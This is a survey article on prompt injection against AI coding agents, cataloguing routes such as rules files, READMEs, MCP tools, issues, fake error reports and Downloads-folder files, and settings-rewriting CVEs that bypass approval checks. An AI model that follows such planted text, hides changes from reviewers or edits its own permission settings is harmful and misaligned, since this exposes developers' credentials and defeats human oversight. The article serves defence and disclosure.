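# Prompt injection vulnerabilities in AI coding agents and IDE assistants

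## How coding agents work and how text can take control of them

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit a software project's files, run commands and use the network. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q all offer one. Some run in a terminal and others inside a code editor, or IDE (integrated development environment). Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of AI coding tools into three generations: code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022, and, from about 2024, agents that act on the project themselves.

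Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. With coding agents it is nearly always indirect, meaning that the attacker leaves the text where the agent will read it during ordinary work, such as in a project's documentation, a bug report or a web page, instead of typing it into the agent. If the attack works, the agent follows the attacker's instructions on the developer's machine, and it may well finish the developer's own task too.

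### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. The rest is the job of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how this works in Codex, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, outlined much the same cycle for coding agents in general:

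1. The developer types a request, for instance to fix a failing test.
2. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains the vendor's instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user or the project, a note on the current folder, and finally the request.
3. The model responds with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a file or run a command.
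4. The harness checks the tool call against its permissions. It may let the call through, ask the developer, or refuse.
5. If the call passes, the harness executes it.
6. The harness adds the result (the file's contents, the error message, the web page) to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of calls. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, so a planted sentence that the agent reads early stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

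### Data and instructions in one stream

Vendors label the parts of a prompt. Every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, in descending order: system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results have their own label, and the model should use their contents without following any instructions in them.

Nothing outside the model enforces the labels. In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a researcher who assessed Copilot's agent mode explains that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, sends the system text, the user's request and the tool output to Copilot's servers as separate items. The servers then combine them into a single text for the model.

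Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the user's input to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level there are no separate categories of data and instruction. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks it very possible that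 nobody will ever fully fix it in language models.

Models' internal activity also provides some evidence that the style of a text can override its role label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied it to a conversation labeled entirely as "user" text, which included passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

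Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, but a second test suggests that the confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed. When the researchers reworded one type of injected text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

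Training may still help. In one of the same paper's experiments, plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist largely by recognising familiar attacks, rather than by keeping track of where text came from. If so, a model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

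### What a hijacked agent can reach

When someone injects instructions into a chatbot, it produces bad text that the user can read and reject. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents, which turn the same instructions into commands, file edits and network requests. Unless something restricts it, the agent acts with the developer's privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "any command you could run" among the things the agent can use.

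A programmer's machine typically holds private source code, keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials and access tokens for services such as GitHub. Some developers can also publish software packages that thousands of others install, so one stolen token puts all those users at risk. GitLab warns in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that credentials exposed on a workstation can give attackers access to other systems.

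The attacker doesn't need to know where credentials are stored. In tests by Liu and colleagues on 2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot, injected text told an assistant to find cloud credentials. The assistant started scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full scan was too slow. An attacker using conventional malware would have had to write that logic in advance.

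### Four barriers

Four barriers stand between a planted sentence and a stolen key, although few users have all of them switched on.

- The model's refusal should stop injected text from turning into a tool call.
- The trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts a newly opened folder, should stop the folder's own settings and automatic commands from taking effect unseen.
- The approval prompt, which asks whether the agent may carry out one particular action, should stop actions that the developer doesn't want. An allowlist names commands or destinations that need no such question.
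- The sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on files and network access, should contain the damage when everything else has failed.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. Both controls have gaps by design. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that the agent can read files and search code without approval. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, not tools that the user connects through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link an agent to outside tools and data).

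Another language model may answer the approval prompt instead of a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option.

To measure how much the barriers help, Zhu and colleagues ran six harnesses on the same model, GLM-5.2, with individual protections on and off. They judged whether an attack succeeded by its effects, such as a deleted file or a secret arriving at a server, rather than by what the model wrote. The table gives the share of these checks in which the attack succeeded.

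| Protection | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of actions before they run | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Blocking network access | 57.1% | 0.8% |

Each row comes from a different set of tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the protections. The reviewer in the first row was a second model, not a human, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully people read approval prompts. Network blocking had a near-perfect figure, but with it the agents passed 24.5 percentage points fewer of the checks on their legitimate work, almost entirely because that work also needed the network.

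### One sentence in a README

An invented example shows how the barriers interact. A developer downloads an open-source library and asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Someone has added a sentence to the installation notes in the README, the file that introduces the project, telling automated tools to turn off confirmations for this project and then run a setup check before touching the tests. The setup check is a script that looks for access tokens.

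| What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The developer opens the folder and accepts the trust prompt. | The trust prompt, had the developer declined it and inspected the project first. |
| The agent reads the README, and the harness adds the text to the prompt. | Nothing, in most set-ups. Reading the README is a normal part of the job. |
| The model proposes a change to a settings file that turns approval prompts off. | The model's refusal; an approval prompt for the edit; a sandbox that makes settings files read-only. |
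| The model proposes running the setup check. | The model's refusal; the sandbox, by denying the script access to files or the network. The approval prompt has gone. |
| The script reads a GitHub token and sends it to the attacker's server. | The sandbox alone, by hiding the token or blocking the connection. |

The settings change is the most important step because it removes a barrier to running the command. It also looks harmless, since it is a one-line edit to a project file and involves no command or network traffic. A developer who has already approved a dozen edits that morning may well approve this one.

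The trust prompt appears before the agent has read anything, when the developer has the least information, and declining it often means working without the agent. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode and checking them for anything that runs commands before granting trust. That is sound advice, but the check could easily miss a suspicious sentence in a README, because it is not executable configuration.

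GitHub's researcher carried out the main parts of this chain against Copilot in 2025, in separate demonstrations. Each started from text in a GitHub issue (an entry in a project's public bug tracker). In two of them, the agent read the user's GitHub token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without asking. In another, the agent edited a settings file, and VS Code launched a program in response before the researcher could review the edit. GitHub and the VS Code team have since added a confirmation before the agent opens a new web address and barred it from editing files outside the workspace, the project folder where it is allowed to work.

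### Failures of the model and failures of the harness

For one of those token leaks to work, the model had to follow text in a bug report and VS Code had to mistake the attacker's web address for that of a trusted site. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which manipulates what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. A harness can stop an injected model by refusing the action, but a harness that runs an attacker's code by itself is unsafe even when the model behaves perfectly.

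Claude Code has had flaws of the second kind. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust prompt. A later flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had accepted the prompt. Neither flaw depended on the model following injected text, so better training would not have helped. The software did things in the wrong order, which an ordinary update could correct, but there is no comparably clean fix for a model's tendency to follow planted text.

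Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, made a similar distinction when it added coding agents in Berlin in 2026. Its rules excluded "model jailbreaks or prompt outputs that do not cross security boundaries" and any attack that relied on the user having turned permissions off. Rashidi reports that contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), though several attempts on Claude Code and Codex repeated flaws the vendors already knew about.

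Flaws of this sort usually receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, a public label made up of a year and a serial number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* give the identifier's purpose as letting different parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The two Claude Code flaws are CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. Many flaws also get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The two Claude Code flaws score 8.8 and 7.5, so both are high.

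A CVSS score measures technical severity. It doesn't estimate how many people attackers have hit or, where an attack depends on the model following injected text, how often the model will do so. CVE identifiers cover both sorts of failure. CVE-2025-53773, a Copilot flaw that scores 7.8, let injected text change a setting so that later commands ran without approval, much as in the README example.

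## Where the injected text comes from

An attacker can leave text for a coding agent in many places besides a README. These places differ in who can write to them and in whether the developer is likely to see the text before the agent acts on it. An attacker has to get past a company's reviewers to change its private code, but anyone with a free account can file an issue on most public projects. Most of the cases below come from security firms that sell defences against such attacks, and the success rates are the firms' own figures.

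### Rules files and hidden characters

A rules file is a project file that the agent loads as standing instructions. Codex, Cursor and several other agents share a format, AGENTS.md. Claude Code has its own, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Google Cloud distinguishes these files from project files that trigger commands, for instance when someone opens the project or starts a debugger. A rules file can influence which tools the agent uses and which files it trusts, but it doesn't run anything itself.

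Rules files are useful to attackers because the agent is supposed to obey them. An injection in a README or a web page works only if the model mistakes data for instructions, whereas a model that follows a malicious rules file can be behaving as its designers intended. The text doesn't have to be hidden. Prompt Security, a firm that sells defences, made an agent email internal data to an outside address by using a plainly visible AGENTS.md, which VS Code adds to its chat automatically.

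Attackers can make injected text harder for a reviewer to catch by writing it in Unicode characters that have no visible shape. Many of these characters have legitimate uses, such as joining emoji or marking a switch between left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. An editor may display nothing where they occur, but the model receives their character codes and can often read the message they spell out.

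The security firm Pillar used this trick in an attack it named the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes tests on both products in early 2025. The developer had to add a poisoned rules file to a project, perhaps from a public directory where programmers share them, and then make an ordinary request. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the agent produced one that loaded a script from an attacker's website. Its reply didn't mention the script. The hidden text had presented the script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it. Pillar showed the same attack on Copilot.

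Karliner calls the attack virtually invisible to developers. That is fair for the rules file, since the hidden characters didn't show up in GitHub's review pages either. But the script appeared in the generated page as ordinary code, so anyone who read that code before publishing the page could have noticed it.

Neither vendor accepted the report as a vulnerability. Cursor decided on 6 March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained that position two days later after Pillar sent more evidence. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. But GitHub (2025) announced on 1 May that github.com now displays a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view the file on github.com, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a copy on a developer's machine.

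Software can also write a rules file. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a compromised code library checks whether it is running inside Codex. If so, it creates an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. A malicious library that is already running can do plenty of damage without an agent, but the injection also gives it a way into the project's source code through a change that appears to be the agent's work. Checking the repository beforehand wouldn't reveal the file, because it doesn't exist until the library runs.

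Backslash Security, another company that sells defences, recommends auditing rules files as carefully as build scripts and never running Codex unattended on a repository that someone else wrote.

### README files and setup notes

An agent should treat README files and code comments as information, but it often has a good reason to follow instructions in them. If a developer asks it to get a project running, it needs to follow the installation notes. Anyone who contributes to the project, or to any library the project uses, can write this text.

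0DIN, a security research team at Mozilla, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code using instructions that look entirely normal. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* dates the demonstration to 25 June 2026. The user only had to ask Claude Code to set up a project from GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, the repository contained no malicious instructions or code.

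OffSeq's *0DIN* outlines the steps. Setup failed with an error, and Claude Code ran the initialisation command suggested as the fix. That command fetched text from the attacker's DNS records and executed it. (DNS, the internet's address book, also lets domain owners publish short text entries.) The text opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine over which the attacker can send commands. The attacker then had the developer's access, which Tom's Hardware says includes documents, passwords and browser sessions.

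A malware scanner that checks a repository's files may miss this attack because the harmful code is stored elsewhere. The attacker could even publish a harmless DNS entry and replace it after the scan. A tool that looks for injected instructions would also struggle, because the setup notes resemble those of thousands of honest projects. The attack still needs a step that downloads text and runs it, which a careful reviewer could object to, but many legitimate installers do the same.

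A clean scan therefore can't establish that a repository is safe for an agent to set up. Restricting what the commands can do when they run offers better protection. Blocking network access, including DNS lookups, would have stopped this attack. The attack didn't rely on a conventional software vulnerability, so Anthropic has no obvious bug to patch.

### Skills and tool descriptions

Developers also install text for their agents on purpose. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular task. An MCP server, which connects an agent to an outside service, supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the harness passes those descriptions to the model. An attacker has to publish a skill or server and persuade the developer to install it, or take over one the developer already uses.

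A developer can read a skill before installing it. Tool descriptions are easier to overlook because they usually go to the model without appearing in the conversation. Security researchers call an attack through these descriptions tool poisoning. Even if a package was harmless when the developer checked it, a later update can add malicious text unless the developer has pinned its version.

### Issues and pull requests

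A legitimate tool can still deliver text written by an attacker. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) with GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets an agent read issues and propose code changes through the user's account.

The researchers set up an account for a fictional user, with one public repository and several private ones, and planted an issue on the public one. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

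Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so the leak also required the user to approve the steps or to have turned off the approval prompts. Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully. Claude Desktop is a general assistant rather than a dedicated coding agent, but Invariant argues that the problem affects any agent connected to the same server.

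The server worked as intended. It had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant concluded that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem with a patch. The firm recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, or limiting each session to a single repository.

In August 2025, GitHub started scanning its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This would catch some of the most damaging leaks, because access tokens have a recognisable format. It would probably miss the leaks in Invariant's demonstration, such as a salary, which a scanner can't tell from any other number.

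Planted issues are publicly visible, so a maintainer may spot them, but agents that process issues automatically in CI pipelines may read them before any person does.

### Error reports

Sending a fake error report may require only a key that the victim has published, whereas filing an issue requires an account. Sentry, a popular service for tracking software errors, gives each project a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which lets an application submit reports but not read them. Websites include the DSN in code that visitors' browsers download, so any visitor can copy it and submit a fake report.

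*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 9 June 2026) described an attack it named "agentjacking". Researchers at Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, submitted errors to Sentry containing a fake "Resolution" section formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. The attack required a developer to have connected an agent to Sentry through MCP, given it permission to run commands, and asked it to fix unresolved errors. The agent retrieved the fake report, then downloaded and ran a package that the researchers controlled.

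Hackread's *Agentjacking* lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the affected tools, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The package ran with the developer's privileges and checked which credentials and private repositories it could reach. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

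Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose DSNs accepted injected errors, but it didn't compromise all of them. It reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran its code. Its 85% success rate comes from its own tests of the attack. The chance that a given company with a public DSN will fall victim also depends on whether anyone there uses an agent in the way the attack requires.

Tenet also says that existing security products can't detect the attack, because every action in it is authorised. News and Tech Updates' *Tenet’s ‘Agentjacking’ Attack Turns Sentry Errors Into Code Execution* (2026) finds this hard to substantiate, and notes that command approval, sandboxing or restricted network access could interrupt the attack. It also points out that Sentry's MCP server only retrieved the text. The agent ran the command with a separate tool, so a company that checked each connection separately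 could easily miss the danger.

Tenet had reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sentry acknowledged the problem but decided not to fix it, calling it "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker could avoid the filter by wording the report differently. Sentry has a point, because genuine errors also come from strangers' browsers with the same public key, so it has no reliable way to tell them apart from fakes. The problem isn't confined to Sentry, since Cloudflare and Datadog use the same kind of public write key, according to TechSpective (2026).

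### Web pages

Coding agents look things up online, so an attacker can reach them by putting instructions on a page they will visit. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-31854* (2026), the model in Cursor versions before 2.0 might follow malicious instructions on a website it visited. If the attacker also had a way around Cursor's allowlist, commands could run automatically, without the user intending it.

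The attack required some action by the user, presumably a request that led the agent to the page. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24747* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31854* (2026) gives it 8.7 using a newer version of the scoring system. When the record appeared in March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.0. INCIBE's entry lists it as a command injection bug, which suggests the fix changed how Cursor checks commands rather than how the model treats text on web pages.

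### The Downloads folder

A website can also leave a rules file on the developer's machine. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, began with a real incident. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file disguised as engineering guidelines in the Downloads folder, and nobody knows how the file got there.

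Forever then showed that a web page could have put it there. Web pages can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default and show a notification, whereas Brave asks first.

The attack requires a developer to start an agent in the Downloads folder, although Forever tells security leaders that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. People start agents there to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever says about half of its customers run an agent there, but its customers are companies, so this doesn't mean that half of developers do.

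Codex also follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The user may have answered the trust prompt weeks before the malicious file arrived.

In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, since Codex refused short requests to install a package. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file to send the user's login token to their server, and it worked about half the time. They found Claude much harder to fool, but the percentages don't measure how much harder, because the two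 attacks had different methods and goals. Both attacks worked by making the agent change its own settings.

Forever says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to follow the rules file in their folder. That seems too generous to the companies, because a harness could ask the user again when a new rules file appears in a folder the user has already trusted.

### The routes compared

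The table lists the routes roughly in order of the access an attacker needs, from most to least. Hidden characters can make the injected text harder to see on any route.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Would the developer see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file in a project | A change that the project accepts, a shared file that the developer adopts, or a compromised library | Yes, on opening the file, unless the text uses hidden characters |
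| README, setup notes or code comment | A change that the project accepts, or a project or library of the attacker's own that the developer uses | Yes, on opening the file, but it may look like normal documentation |
| Third-party skill | A published skill that the developer installs | Yes, if they read it before installing it and after each update |
| MCP tool description | Control of an MCP server that the developer connects | Rarely, because it usually goes straight to the model |
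| Issue or pull request | An account, if the repository is public | Yes, if they read it before the agent does |
| Error report | A public key copied from the victim's website | Only if they open the report in the error tracker first |
| Web page | A page that the agent visits | Seldom, because the agent reads it on their behalf |
| Rules file in the Downloads folder | A page that the developer's browser visits | Perhaps a download notification, but not the text unless they open the file |

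## Injected text that rewrites the agent's settings

Developers use coding agents mainly to edit files, so harnesses often apply weaker checks to edits than to commands. But a workspace also contains files that control which programs the editor starts, and sometimes files that control which actions the harness allows without approval. An agent that can change those files can expand its own permissions without anyone's approval.

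As in the README example, injected text leads the agent to edit a configuration file, and the editor or the agent then acts on the new settings. Those settings can cause a program to run without the agent asking to run it, so an approval prompt that covers only commands may never appear.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger identified several such files in his Embrace The Red blog post *GitHub Copilot*. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman add Git's configuration to these in their Black Hat conference talk *Bad Vibes*. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences.

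| File | What an injected edit can do |
|---|---|
| Editor settings | Turn off approval prompts, or replace a program that the editor calls |
| Task definitions | Add a command to the project's build steps |
| MCP configuration | Register the attacker's program as a tool server |
| Git configuration | Make Git or the editor start a program during ordinary version-control work |
| Another agent's configuration | Let a different agent run commands without asking |

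### Turning off Copilot's approval prompts

Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could write files in the workspace without approval and saved its edits straight to disk. He looked for a project setting to exploit and found one that turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it, so victims didn't have to install anything extra.

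In his demonstration, Rehberger put the injected text in a source code file and asked Copilot about it. Copilot added the setting, which took effect immediately, and then ran a command that opened a calculator. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. He also got it to work with invisible characters, but calls that version very unreliable. Models often refused it, and VS Code typically shows an indicator when a file contains such characters.

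VS Code let the user review each edit and choose "keep" or "undo". GitHub explains that the file had already changed on disk by then, so "keep" did nothing. VS Code also reloaded its settings files after each change. Pressing "undo" could restore the old settings, but not reverse a command that had already run.

Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix on 12 August. Rehberger says that Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported it, and that another researcher, Ari Marzouk, seems to have found it in parallel.

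MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.8. The day after the record appeared, CISA listed no known exploitation. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code, a separate product, so a company that relied on the record alone could have overlooked its VS Code users.

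Persistent Security's *Part III* calls the flaw "wormable", meaning an attack could spread by itself. Rehberger also argues that once the attacker's code runs on one machine, it can add the injected text to the developer's other projects, which colleagues then download. Each new infection would still need an agent to read the text and a model to follow it, so the spread would be less certain than a conventional worm's.

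### Starting a program through Cursor's MCP configuration

In Cursor, an attacker could skip turning off approvals. An MCP server on a developer's machine is a program that the harness launches using a command in the MCP configuration file. In mid-2025, Cursor would launch any server added to that file immediately, without the user's approval.

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, named the resulting attack CurXecute. Abu works at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells protection for AI agents. In the demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to Slack, and the attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent read the post and proposed an "improvement" to the MCP configuration. Cursor ran the attacker's command as soon as the proposed edit reached the disk, even if the user then rejected the edit.

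According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), Cursor required approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, often used for configuration) but not to create one. An attacker could therefore add an MCP configuration to any project that lacked one. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, says that an attacker would need to chain the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability".

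Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. Its severity score is 8.6. Abu names version 1.3 as the fixed release, but NVD lists 1.3.9, which is safer to rely on. The attack needed both the unapproved file and the automatic start, so asking the user for approval at either point could have interrupted it.

### IDEsaster

These two cases are part of a larger pattern. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on IDEsaster, Marzouk's name for more than 30 vulnerabilities he had found over six months in AI code editors and the extensions that add agents to them. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The flaws had received 24 CVE identifiers by then. Marzouk said he was most surprised that several "universal attack chains" worked against every AI editor he tested.

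The editors that coding agents run in have long been able to run a project's build tasks, call outside programs to check code, and download supporting files. Marzouk argues that these features were reasonably safe while people wrote the settings that control them, but that once an agent can write those settings, anyone who can inject text into the agent can use the features too.

Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes one example involving PHP, a programming language. VS Code has a setting that names the program it uses to check PHP code. The injected text makes the agent do two things:

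1. Replace the contents of an executable file that is already in the workspace with the attacker's code.
2. Change the PHP setting to point to that file.

The editor then runs the file as soon as someone opens or creates a PHP file. The agent itself has only edited two files. The agent probably reuses an existing executable because, on macOS and Linux, a newly created file doesn't normally have permission to run. JetBrains editors had a similar weakness in the files where they store project information. Marzouk also found that automatically downloading remote JSON schemas, which define how a data file should be structured, could leak data.

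Malicious repositories could abuse such settings long before coding agents existed, and VS Code's defence was the trust prompt. But an agent may rewrite the settings hours or months after the user has answered the prompt, and the trust the user gave the original files then extends to whatever the agent has written.

The 24 CVE identifiers don't represent 24 independent mistakes, because Cursor and Windsurf are both built on VS Code's source code, and one dangerous feature can produce a separate CVE in each product. The finding that every product was vulnerable also doesn't mean that every attack worked in every product, or worked reliably. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that interviewed Marzouk, says he now works at Microsoft, which makes some of the affected software.

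Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773 in August, but Marzouk found a way around the fix. In a November post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, he said that Microsoft had also fixed the bypass, under the identifier CVE-2025-64660.

Cursor also needed two attempts to protect its editor settings. According to RedGem's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), version 1.3.9 fixed a flaw that let attackers change them through injected text. Geordie's *Technical Advisory* (2025) describes a bypass, CVE-2025-61590, in which the agent changed the same kind of settings in a workspace file, which VS Code uses to group folders into one project. Cursor fixed the bypass in version 1.7.

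Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, who sent similar reports to many vendors, say that some disagreed that using prompt injection to run an attacker's program is a severe issue.

Marzouk concludes that vendors can't eliminate this class of vulnerability in the short term, because existing editors weren't designed with agents in mind. That seems right for the class as a whole. Individual attacks are easier to stop, because each one depends on the agent writing to a particular file, and a harness that recognises the file can ask the user before allowing the write.

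### One file, several names

A harness that protects named files usually compares the path in the agent's request with a list of protected paths. But the operating system may accept many paths for the same file. If the harness fails to match one of these to the list, the agent can write to the protected file without an approval prompt.

CVE-2025-59944 arose because Cursor and the operating system treated capital letters in file names differently. Cursor asked for confirmation before the agent changed its MCP configuration file, but it checked only for the exact lower-case name. Windows and macOS ignore capitalisation in file names by default. According to Lakera, which sells AI security products and whose researcher Brett Gustafson found the flaw, an agent could ask to create the file with some letters capitalised. Cursor treated this as a new, unprotected file, but the operating system opened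 the existing configuration, and Cursor then loaded what the attacker had written. This would have failed on a typical Linux system, where the two names refer to different files.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025) lists Cursor versions up to 1.6.23 as vulnerable. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw by converting paths to a standard form and ignoring capitalisation when comparing them.

The severity scores for this bug vary widely. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) shows 8.1, the score from GitHub, which assigned the identifier. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) shows NVD's score of 9.8. NVD rated the attack as easy and requiring nothing from the user. GitHub rated it as difficult and requiring some user action, which is closer to the facts, since someone has to run an agent on text that the attacker controls.

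Lakera concludes that protections should consider the intent behind an action instead of its syntax, but that advice is doubtful for this bug. Cursor's fix was a few lines of ordinary path handling, and it produces the same result every time. Judging intent would probably require another language model, which could make mistakes.

Paths can differ in more than capitalisation and still lead to the same file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe examples on Windows, which can keep a short alternative name for a file or folder for compatibility with DOS, its predecessor. Windows also lets a program refer to a file's contents by adding a suffix to the file's name. A harness that checks only how a path ends will miss both.

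Converting every path to a standard form handles different spellings of the same path, but it doesn't help if the agent can move the file. When a user allowed Claude Code to make edits automatically, it also accepted commands that moved or copied files within the workspace, but it blocked moving a file directly onto its own settings file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman got around this by renaming the folder that contained the settings, editing the file while it was no longer at a protected path, and then changing the folder's name back.

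To prevent this, a harness has to protect both the file and its parent folder, and apply the same rule to every tool that can move either one. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found various file-handling flaws in 15 products, which suggests that few vendors had done this.

### Asking before sensitive edits

Microsoft's main response was to make VS Code ask the user before the agent edits certain files. The release notes of 11 September, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), announced this for system folders, dotfiles and anything outside the workspace. The same release renamed the setting that approves everything, did not carry over users' existing choices, and added a warning on first use. Microsoft had noticed that people were turning the setting on without much thought. The warning also gives users a chance to notice if injected text has turned it on.

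VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), published on 11 November, covers CVE-2025-62222, a high-severity flaw that let a prompt-injected agent bypass the new check. The fix made the check treat newly created files like modified ones. Cursor had fixed nearly the same mistake three months earlier. Another VS Code advisory with the same title and date covers CVE-2025-62449, which Microsoft fixed by validating the paths the agent gives to the editing tools.

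*RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) describes a later bypass that used a Copilot tool able to edit and move a file in a single operation. Before asking for confirmation, the tool checked the file's original location but not its destination. Injected text could therefore make the agent create a harmless file and move it over Git's configuration. When VS Code next contacted GitHub to look for updates, Git ran the attacker's command and sent out the user's access token.

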